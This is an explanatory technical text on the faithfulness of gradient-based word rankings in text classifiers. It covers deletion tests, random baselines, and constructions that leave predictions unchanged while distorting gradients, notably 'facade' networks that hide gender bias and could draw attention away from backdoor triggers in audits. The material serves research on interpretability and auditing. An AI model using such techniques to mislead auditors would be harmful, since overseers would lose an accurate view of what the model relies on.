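The main objection to deletion tests is that developers train classifiers on whole texts, not on texts with words missing. The prediction may therefore change because the text is damaged, not because a particular word is gone. Harbecke and Alt imagine a classifier that labels ungrammatical text as negative. It correctly classifies "It's a masterpiece." as positive, but removing almost any word would change the prediction to negative. The same damage to a negative review would not change the prediction. Comprehensiveness would then be high for positive reviews and low for negative ones, however the words were ranked.

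Comparing two rankings on the same texts removes part of this problem, but one ranking's deletions may damage the texts more than the other's. A review without its articles still reads like a headline, but removing its verbs may make it unintelligible. The off-manifold theory raises a similar concern about gradients.

One remedy is to fine-tune the classifier on texts with words removed, so that the test texts resemble its training data. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, object that this tests a modified model, when an auditor needs to know about the one in use. They keep the original model and instead change the comparison used in the test.

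### Comparison with random rankings

ICE keeps the top 20 per cent of a text's tokens and measures how much of the prediction survives. The measure is

(s(kept) − s(empty)) / (s(full) − s(empty)),

where s is the model's score for the predicted class. Basu and Chakraborty give an example with a full-text score of 0.78, an empty-text score of 0.50 and a score of 0.72 for the kept words, so 0.22/0.28, or 79 per cent, survives. They then repeat the measurement with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the ranking beats, so 50 per cent is chance level.

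Removing the random sets causes similar damage, so a ranking gets no credit for damage that any removal would cause. In a related test on the reasoning steps of language models, Basu and Chakraborty compared win rates with plain comprehensiveness in 120 settings. The two measures gave different verdicts in 44 per cent of them, and in nearly all of those cases only the verdict from plain comprehensiveness was favourable.

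One study tested word rankings from seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English classification tasks. When all but the top-ranked tokens were deleted, 14 of the 28 gradient rankings had win rates below the 50 per cent expected by chance, compared with 4 of the 28 rankings by attention weight. Six of the 14 were within five points of chance, which is about the margin of error, but GPT-2's win rate on e-SNLI was 29.5 per cent. In some short film reviews, the gradient ranking for Llama 3.1 put the opening "a" first, ahead of adjectives such as "gorgeous" and "witty". The same model's gradient ranking had the highest win rate in the study, 97.2 per cent on e-SNLI.

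The result also depends on how the tester removes words. As an alternative to deletion, Basu and Chakraborty replace the removed words with tokens from other texts, excluding words that point to a label. In their example, the share of the prediction that remains drops from 79 to 39 per cent with this method. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, the attention ranking's win rate fell from 86.4 to 42.6 per cent, while the gradient ranking's hardly changed. On 100 film-review sentences with GPT-2, the gradient ranking won 52.8 per cent of comparisons when words were deleted, but only 22.0 per cent when they were replaced with a token for unknown words.

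Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting at least two removal methods and treating any difference between their results as uncertainty about the ranking. That seems sensible, but two methods can agree and still share a fault. For example, replacing deleted words with filler keeps the text's length, but "gorgeous a seductive an" is hardly closer to the training data than "gorgeous seductive".

Basu and Chakraborty also tested BERT. On IMDB reviews, the gradient ranking significantly beat random sets of words for 57 per cent of the texts, compared with 33 per cent for attention and none for LIME or integrated gradients. On the much shorter SST-2 sentences, the gradient ranking did not significantly beat random sets for any text, while LIME did for 11 per cent. They don't state how they reduce a gradient to one number, so none of these results can be confidently credited to the norm.

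### Controlling how many words remain

Soft tests use each word's score, between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping its embedding, instead of keeping or removing a fixed share of words. Embeddings that aren't kept are set to zero. Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that this favours methods with high average scores, because they keep more of the text. On IMDB reviews with Llama 3.1, random scores kept 80 words on average and plain gradient scores kept 21. The random scores got the better sufficiency result, 0.132 against 0.087 (higher is better).

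A remedy from January 2026 raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score matches a target. Suppose one method gives four words the scores 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.29, and another gives them 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.45. With a target of 0.45, α is 0.5 for the first method and 1 for the second, and the two sets of scores become identical. Without this adjustment, the second method would keep about 50% more words, although both methods rank the words in the same order.

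Huang and Chan repeated the comparison with Llama and Mistral under this control, averaging over many targets. The gradient scores now beat random scores for sufficiency with both models on IMDB and SST-2, but they did worse than random for comprehensiveness with both models on SST-2. Most methods beat random scores only at targets above one half, so they were little help in picking out a few decisive words.

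The control equalises the expected number of words, not the information in them as its name implies, and ten rare words can carry more information than ten common ones. An ordinary deletion test with a fixed K already equalises the number of words, so it never had the fault that the control corrects. Huang and Chan ran the gradient method with a software library's default settings and don't specify how it combines the entries of a gradient. Its results are very close to those for gradient times input, which suggests that neither score kept its sign.

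### Gradient norms in the 2025 comparisons

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to produce explanations and compared it with established methods on ten faithfulness measures, most of which remove or restore parts of the input. The table gives the plain gradient method's average rank over the ten measures, where 1 is best, and where that average places it among the nine methods.

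| Dataset and network | Average rank | Place among nine |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, LSTM | 5.2 | 6th |
| IMDB, transformer | 5.9 | 7th |
| AG News (news topics), LSTM | 4.7 | 5th |
| AG News, transformer | 5.8 | 6th |

These middling rankings are weak evidence about the norm. Guo and colleagues used the default settings of Captum, a software library that returns an absolute value for every entry of an embedding, and they don't state how they turned those values into one score per word. They also gave LIME only ten altered copies of each text, far fewer than in the planted-shortcut study, so its low rankings are weak evidence too. On AG News with the transformer, occlusion tied for first and feature ablation came last, although both methods blank out one feature at a time. They may have differed in whether they blanked a whole word or a single entry of its embedding. Small choices like this can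 evidently affect the results more than the difference between methods does.

Abbasi and colleagues state that they reduce both the gradient and gradient times input to a single score with the L1 norm, so gradient times input loses its sign. NormXLogit needs no gradient. It multiplies the Euclidean norm of a word's input embedding by the logit that the classifier's output layer gives when it receives only that word's final representation.

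A token's embedding has the same length in every text, regardless of how the classifier uses it, and rare tokens tend to have longer embeddings. In the summing classifier from an earlier section, "awful" and "the" had the same gradient norm, but the embedding of "awful" has length 2.0 and that of "the" has length 0.32. The table shows comprehensiveness averaged over several fractions of words removed.

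| Model and dataset | Random | Gradient norm | Embedding norm | NormXLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.245 | 0.331 | 0.311 | 0.423 |
| BERT, MNLI | 0.361 | 0.460 | 0.393 | 0.556 |
| BERT, QNLI (questions and answers) | 0.273 | 0.360 | 0.304 | 0.402 |
| DeBERTa, SST-2 | 0.266 | 0.320 | 0.360 | 0.386 |
| DeBERTa, MNLI | 0.445 | 0.535 | 0.473 | 0.566 |
| DeBERTa, QNLI | 0.306 | 0.365 | 0.339 | 0.474 |
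| Llama 2, SST-2 | 0.256 | 0.216 | 0.299 | 0.341 |
| Llama 2, MNLI | 0.421 | 0.364 | 0.420 | 0.519 |
| Llama 2, QNLI | 0.284 | 0.334 | 0.272 | 0.363 |

The gradient norm beat random rankings on BERT and its relative DeBERTa every time. DecompX, a method built for BERT-like networks, scored 0.574, 0.585 and 0.460 on BERT's three tasks, and the gradient norm's lead over random rankings was a quarter to a half as large as DecompX's. NormXLogit also beat the gradient norm in every comparison, but Abbasi and colleagues report that it falls behind the gradient methods on sufficiency. They suggest that it picks words whose importance depends on context, and a sufficiency test removes that context.

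On SST-2, the embedding norm beat random rankings with all three models and the gradient norm with two, even though the embedding norm doesn't depend on how the classifier uses a word in the given text. Removing rare words probably lowers a sentiment classifier's confidence because rare words carry more of the content. A ranking can therefore do fairly well on comprehensiveness without describing the individual decision.

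On Llama 2, the gradient norm did worse than random on SST-2 and MNLI, and also on a fourth task, rating how similar two sentences are. Abbasi and colleagues deleted tokens for Llama 2 but masked them for BERT and DeBERTa. This difference probably doesn't fully explain the poor results, because the norm was also close to chance on Llama 3.2 in the verb-agreement test, which removes no words.

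## Models that classify alike but rank words differently

Suppose two classifiers give the same probabilities for every possible text. Ranking words by deleting them one at a time must then produce the same ranking for both, because a deletion score only compares outputs on texts. Rankings by gradient norm can still differ completely, because a gradient depends on the network's output at points in embedding space right next to a text, where no other text lies, and identical outputs on texts don't determine the outputs at those points.

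### Changing a gradient without changing a prediction

Up to any given length there are finitely many texts, and each is a single point in embedding space. Two different texts differ in at least one position, so they are at least as far apart as the two closest embeddings in the table. That leaves room around every text for a bump function, a smooth function that equals 1 at its centre and 0 outside a small ball. One example is

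b(r) = exp(1 − 1/(1 − r²/ε²)) for r < ε, and b(r) = 0 for r ≥ ε,

where r is the distance from the centre and ε is the radius of the ball. Now take a text x₀ and any vector v of the same size, and define

h(x) = b(|x − x₀|) · [v · (x − x₀)].

This function is zero at x₀, because x − x₀ is zero there. It is also zero at every other text if ε is smaller than the distance from x₀ to the nearest other text. By the product rule, its gradient at x₀ is b(0)v plus a term that contains x − x₀ and is therefore zero. Since b(0) = 1, the gradient is v.

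Adding h to the logit therefore leaves the prediction for every text unchanged but adds v to the gradient at x₀. Choosing v = g* − g changes that gradient from g to any chosen g*. Adding one bump for each text can set the gradient at every text to any value.

In the toy network that classified "I hate the movie", a single bump moves "the" to the top of the ranking and "hate" to the bottom.

| Word | Original gradient | Original norm | Added vector | New gradient | New norm |
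|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | (0, 0.2) | 0.2 | (0, 0) | (0, 0.2) | 0.2 |
| hate | (−1.2, 1.6) | 2.0 | (1.2, −1.6) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| the | (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | (2.8, 0) | (3, 0) | 3.0 |
| movie | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 |

The closest two of these words are 0.14 apart, so a radius of 0.1 is small enough. The added function is also small between texts, never exceeding ε times the length of v, which is 0.34 here. A smaller radius can make that limit arbitrarily small without changing the new gradient.

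Gradient times input and the substitution estimate use the same gradient, so the bump corrupts them too. Integrated gradients changes very little if it takes enough steps, because only the last ε of its path lies inside the ball. A deletion test would show that the new ranking is wrong, since removing "the" has the same small effect as before.

### Adding the same amount to every logit

For classifiers that end in a softmax there is a much simpler construction, which Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, describe. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits. If c(x) is any function of the input and the network adds it to every logit, then

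e^(z_i + c) / Σ e^(z_j + c) = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j),

because the factor e^c cancels. The probabilities stay the same at every point in embedding space, including the points between texts. But each logit's gradient changes by the gradient of c, which can be anything.

Suppose a classifier sorts news into three topics, and the gradient of its "business" logit for the text "shares fall" is (2, 0) at "shares" and (0, 1) at "fall". A second classifier is identical except that it adds three times the second number in the second word's embedding to all three logits. It assigns every text the same topic as the first, but its gradient at "fall" is (0, 4), so it ranks "fall" above "shares".

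In a classifier with one logit and a sigmoid, like the toy network, the probability p determines the logit, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), so two such networks with equal probabilities throughout embedding space also have equal gradients. If they agree only on texts, bumps can still make their gradients differ. In a two-class classifier with two logits and a softmax, adding c to both logits can change their gradients without changing the probabilities, but an analyst can avoid this problem by differentiating the difference between the logits, where c cancels.

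With more classes, the analyst can differentiate the probability. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out its gradient for class k, which is

y_k (∇z_k − Σ y_i ∇z_i),

where y_i is the probability of class i. Anything common to all the logits drops out because the probabilities add up to one. They recommend probabilities over logits in general, with an exception for methods whose gradients vanish as the probability approaches 1. The logarithm of the probability gives the same word ranking, since its gradient is the one above divided by y_k.

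Even the gradient of the loss can differ greatly between two models whose losses are only approximately equal. In an appendix, Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, fast sine wave to the loss. A wave of height 0.001 and frequency 10,000 changes the loss by at most 0.001, but it can change each derivative by up to 10.

### Changing the coordinates of the embeddings

The norm ranking can change even if the network's outputs stay the same. If a developer multiplies every embedding e by an invertible matrix A and replaces the network's input weights W with WA⁻¹, the two changes cancel, because WA⁻¹Ae = We. But by the chain rule, every word gradient is multiplied by the inverse transpose of A.

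Let A = diag(1, 0.5), which halves the second number in every embedding. Two words whose gradients were (1, 0) and (0, 0.8) now have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1.6), so the second word ranks above the first. Each substitution has the same effect as before, but distances along the second axis are halved, so the slope along that axis doubles.

A suitable A can put the words of one sentence in any order if their gradients are linearly independent, as those of 20 words in 768 dimensions normally would be. But the same A applies to every text, so developers can't use it to choose each text's ranking separately, as they could with bumps. They can multiply A⁻¹ into an LSTM's input weights, but BERT normalises its embeddings before the first weights, so they would have to add A⁻¹ as an extra step after the table lookup.

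Rotations don't change the norm because they preserve length. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) notes that, in statistical models that embed categories, many invertible maps can leave the predictions unchanged but, unlike rotations, need not preserve the geometry of the embeddings.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, studied a shift instead of a linear map. They subtracted 1 from every pixel in the input to a handwritten-digit classifier, whose pixel values had ranged from 0 to 1. If a first-layer unit computes w · x + b, changing b to b − w · m cancels a shift of the input by m. With only these constants changed, the network produced the same outputs and gradients as before, but gradient times input gave a different picture. They then designed a shift from a hand-drawn cat to show that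 someone could choose the misleading picture in advance.

The invented two-word text "weak plot" shows how the scores change, using the gradients from the example above. The embedding of "weak" is (0.5, 1) and the embedding of "plot" is (1, 1). The substitution estimate is for replacing either word with "fine", whose embedding is (1, 0).

| Score for "weak" and "plot" | Original | After multiplying by A | After shifting by (1, 0) |
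|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1 and 0.8 | 1 and 1.6 | 1 and 0.8 |
| Gradient times input | 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.5 and 0.8 | 1.5 and 0.8 |
| Substitution estimate | 0.5 and −0.8 | 0.5 and −0.8 | 0.5 and −0.8 |

The linear map A reverses the ranking by gradient norm, and the shift reverses the ranking by gradient times input. The substitution estimate stays the same in both cases. It is the product of the gradient and the difference between two embeddings, so the shift cancels in the difference and A cancels in the product. The version of gradient times input that Dhaubhadel and colleagues used also stays the same, because it first subtracts the vocabulary's average embedding. Dividing the substitution estimate by the distance between the two embeddings would make it depend on A, which changes that distance.

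Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, points out that a network's function fixes the gradient with respect to its inputs, but not with respect to values inside the network, whose coordinates the developer can change. The function therefore fixes the gradient for an image's pixels, which are inputs, but not for the embeddings in a text classifier, which are values inside the network because the inputs are token numbers.

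Kim tested a related case, gradients with respect to weights, which engineers use to decide which parts of a network to remove. In 66 tests on text classifiers, rescaling pairs of weights changed none of the predicted classes, but in the median test only one of the three attention heads with the largest gradients stayed in the top three. Such rescaling also happens in practice, for example when engineers compress a network. However, the public models Kim examined were only slightly unbalanced to begin with, and these tests didn't measure how far word rankings would move.

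Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, consider a second objection, that an analyst has one particular network with one embedding table, and its geometry is a fact about that network. They agree, but reply that any more general claim requires showing that the geometry is stable across random starts and training runs. So in word rankings, the norm can describe one copy of a classifier without describing what the classifier computes from text.

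### A second network that draws the gradients

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, found a practical way to change how a classifier's gradients rank words with little effect on its decisions. They trained a small second network, which they call a facade, to have large gradients at chosen tokens. They also trained it to give every class about the same output, so that it wouldn't affect the decision when added to the classifier.

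They then merged the facade with an ordinary BERT classifier by placing the layers of the two networks side by side and adding their outputs. The BERT classifier determines nearly all the predictions, while the facade dominates the gradients. The merged network is the same size as the larger standard version of BERT and runs on the same code. A developer could make the join harder to spot by shuffling the rows and columns of the weights and adding a little noise, although Wang and colleagues tried this only in preliminary experiments.

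One facade concentrated the gradients on the first token and another on stop words. Wang and colleagues tested both on four tasks: classifying film reviews (SST-2), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), and telling surgeons from physicians by their biographies. They scored each token by the absolute value of gradient times input, divided by the sum of these values over the text. The table gives the percentage of texts in which the top-ranked token was one the facade was meant to promote.

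| Task | First token: original | First token: merged | Stop word: original | Stop word: merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8.3 | 99.5 | 13.9 | 97.2 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.6 | 98.3 | 5.1 | 79.2 |
| Questions | 0.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 | 40.8 |
| Biographies | 5.8 | 97.4 | 2.9 | 87.9 |

Accuracy hardly changed on the three classification tasks. On film reviews it was 92.7 per cent for the original network, 92.8 with the first-token facade and 92.2 with the stop-word facade. The change was larger in question answering, where the share of exactly correct answers fell from 77.0 to 73.4 per cent with the stop-word facade. Wang and colleagues also found that the original and merged networks made the same prediction for 99 per cent of the film reviews and 98 per cent of the sentence pairs. The method also worked on an LSTM, where the first token ranked highest in 81 per cent of film reviews,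 up from 2 per cent.

The facade probably distorts gradient norms as well as these scores, which are dot products, because a large dot product requires either a large gradient or a long embedding. In one test, Wang and colleagues used their version of HotFlip, which repeatedly replaced the token with the largest gradient norm until the prediction changed. In the original sentiment classifier, one replacement was enough for 31.7 per cent of the sentences. With the first-token facade, 31.4 per cent took two, because HotFlip usually replaced the first token first, without changing the prediction.

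A test on biographies shows how a dishonest developer could hide gender bias. Wang and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the training data so that the classifier would learn to rely on gender. In the original network, gender pronouns such as "she" scored 15 per cent above the average token. Wang and colleagues then merged the network with the stop-word facade they had trained on film reviews, without retraining the facade, and the pronouns scored 56 per cent below the average.

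Integrated gradients was much harder to manipulate. It ranked the first token highest in 2.2 per cent of film reviews before the merger and 2.8 per cent after, and it still gave gender pronouns a high score. Wang and colleagues explain that integrated gradients must give the same scores for two networks whose outputs match on all inputs, and the merged network's outputs nearly match the original's. But when they first trained BERT to have small gradients of its own, even integrated gradients ranked the first token highest in 47.8 per cent of film reviews.

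### Projecting the gradient onto the data

If the problem comes from directions in which there are no data, one remedy is to remove those directions from the gradient. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) proposes this for images and tabular data.

One theorem applies to data on a smooth d-dimensional surface in a D-dimensional space. For any classifier and any target gradient, there is another classifier that gives the same output everywhere on the surface but whose gradient there is close to the target. With suitable scaling, the mean squared error between the gradient and the target is at most d/D, because matching the outputs fixes the gradient only in the d directions along the surface. Texts are isolated points, so d is zero and the whole gradient is free, which agrees with the bump argument.

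Their simplest example is a bank that decides on loans using weights of 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. The gradient reveals the discrimination. The bank then adds a third input, the tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income, and adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the logit. This term is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes. But the weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, so gender appears negligible.

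Anders and colleagues also retrained image classifiers so that their explanations showed the number 42, while accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent.

Projecting the gradient onto the tangent space at each input fixes this, and Bordt and colleagues later used the same projection to measure alignment. For the bank, it removes the part of the gradient along (0, 0.4, −1), the direction in which applicants never differ. The honest and the manipulated classifier then both have the gradient (0.90, 0.09, 0.03), and gender ranks first again. A developer who knows about the projection can try to manipulate the projected gradient instead, but this worked far less well in experiments.

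Anders and colleagues estimated the tangent space for images by fitting a flat space through an image's nearest neighbours in the training set. This requires neighbours that are small deformations of the image. The photographs in CIFAR-10 were too sparse for that, so they trained an autoencoder instead, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They left language to future work.

The projection needs directions along the data, which text doesn't have because no text is a small deformation of another. Texts are isolated points, so a strict projection would remove the entire gradient. An analyst could fit a smooth surface through the points, but many surfaces would fit, and each would give a different projection. A flat surface would normally have to fill the whole space to contain every point, so projecting onto it would leave the gradient unchanged.

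DNA is an easier case. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, studied networks that read each nucleotide as a one-hot vector of four numbers. These numbers always add up to 1, so the data lie in a known plane, and subtracting the average of the four derivatives from each derivative removes the part of the gradient at right angles to that plane. On artificial sequences with planted patterns, this clearly improved the agreement between the scores and the true patterns.

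The same correction works for the one-hot vectors of words. The derivative for token b is g · e_b, and subtracting the average over the vocabulary gives g · (e_b − ē), where ē is the average embedding. For the word actually in the text, this is again the score of Dhaubhadel and colleagues. The correction is sensible, but it removes only one of the thousands of directions in which a one-hot vector could move. Real sequences, whether DNA or text, occupy only the corners of the plane, so a bump could still set the remaining derivatives.

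### Who trained the classifier

All these constructions show what a network with given predictions could look like, but not that ordinary training produces such networks. Nothing in gradient descent favours a narrow bump at each text, and the facades of Wang and colleagues had large gradients at stop words only because the training objective rewarded them. On unmanipulated BERT classifiers, ranking by gradient norm found planted tokens almost every time, which would be very unlikely if gradients were arbitrary in practice. In the DNA networks of Majdandzic and colleagues, the gradient mostly stayed close to the plane of the data, but at about 10 to 20 per cent of positions it was more than 45 degrees from that plane.

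Srinivas and Fleuret asked why the gradients of ordinary networks are informative when nothing in training requires them to be. They suggest that a classifier's logits also form a rough model of how the data in each class are distributed, so the gradient points towards more typical examples of the class. To test this, they trained image classifiers with a penalty that made this implicit model either better or worse. They replaced the pixels with the lowest gradient ranking and measured the loss of accuracy. Gradients were a better guide to which pixels were unimportant when the network had a better implicit model.

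These gradients also did better than an ordinary network's own gradients at finding the pixels that didn't matter to that network. This helps anyone who wants a useful picture, but it is a slight problem for faithfulness, because part of what makes a gradient informative seems to come from the data and not from the classifier under study. Srinivas and Fleuret don't know why ordinary training produces a good implicit model. They advise against using logit gradients, except from networks trained to keep their gradients small or to model the data well.

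A developer debugging their own classifier can probably accept this uncertainty, because nobody has tampered with the network and the developer can run a planted-shortcut test on a retrained copy. The ranking may still be wrong for ordinary reasons, such as saturation or randomness from training.

A clean ranking by gradient norm is very weak evidence in an audit if the audited company supplies the model. A bank or a software vendor has a motive to hide what its classifier relies on, and because it controls the weights, it could easily produce a clean ranking with almost no loss of accuracy. In a search for backdoors, the ranking's reliability depends on what the attacker controlled. If the attacker only slipped poisoned texts into the training data, the gradients come from the developer's own training. If the attacker supplied the finished classifier, a facade might draw the largest norms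 away from the trigger, although Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

Switching to LIME or SHAP avoids misleading gradients, but a dishonest supplier can still build a model that manipulates the explanations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes an attack by Slack and colleagues that exploits the unrealistic inputs these methods create. Their model discriminates on real data but not on inputs that look artificial. Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that differ as much as possible, since it is unclear whether one model could manipulate the results of all of them.

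An auditor can also test a specific suspicion without ranking words, by changing "she" to "he" in realistic biographies and comparing the predictions. The facade barely affects the outputs, so it should make no difference to this test. A supplier could pass the test only by changing how the classifier treats real people.
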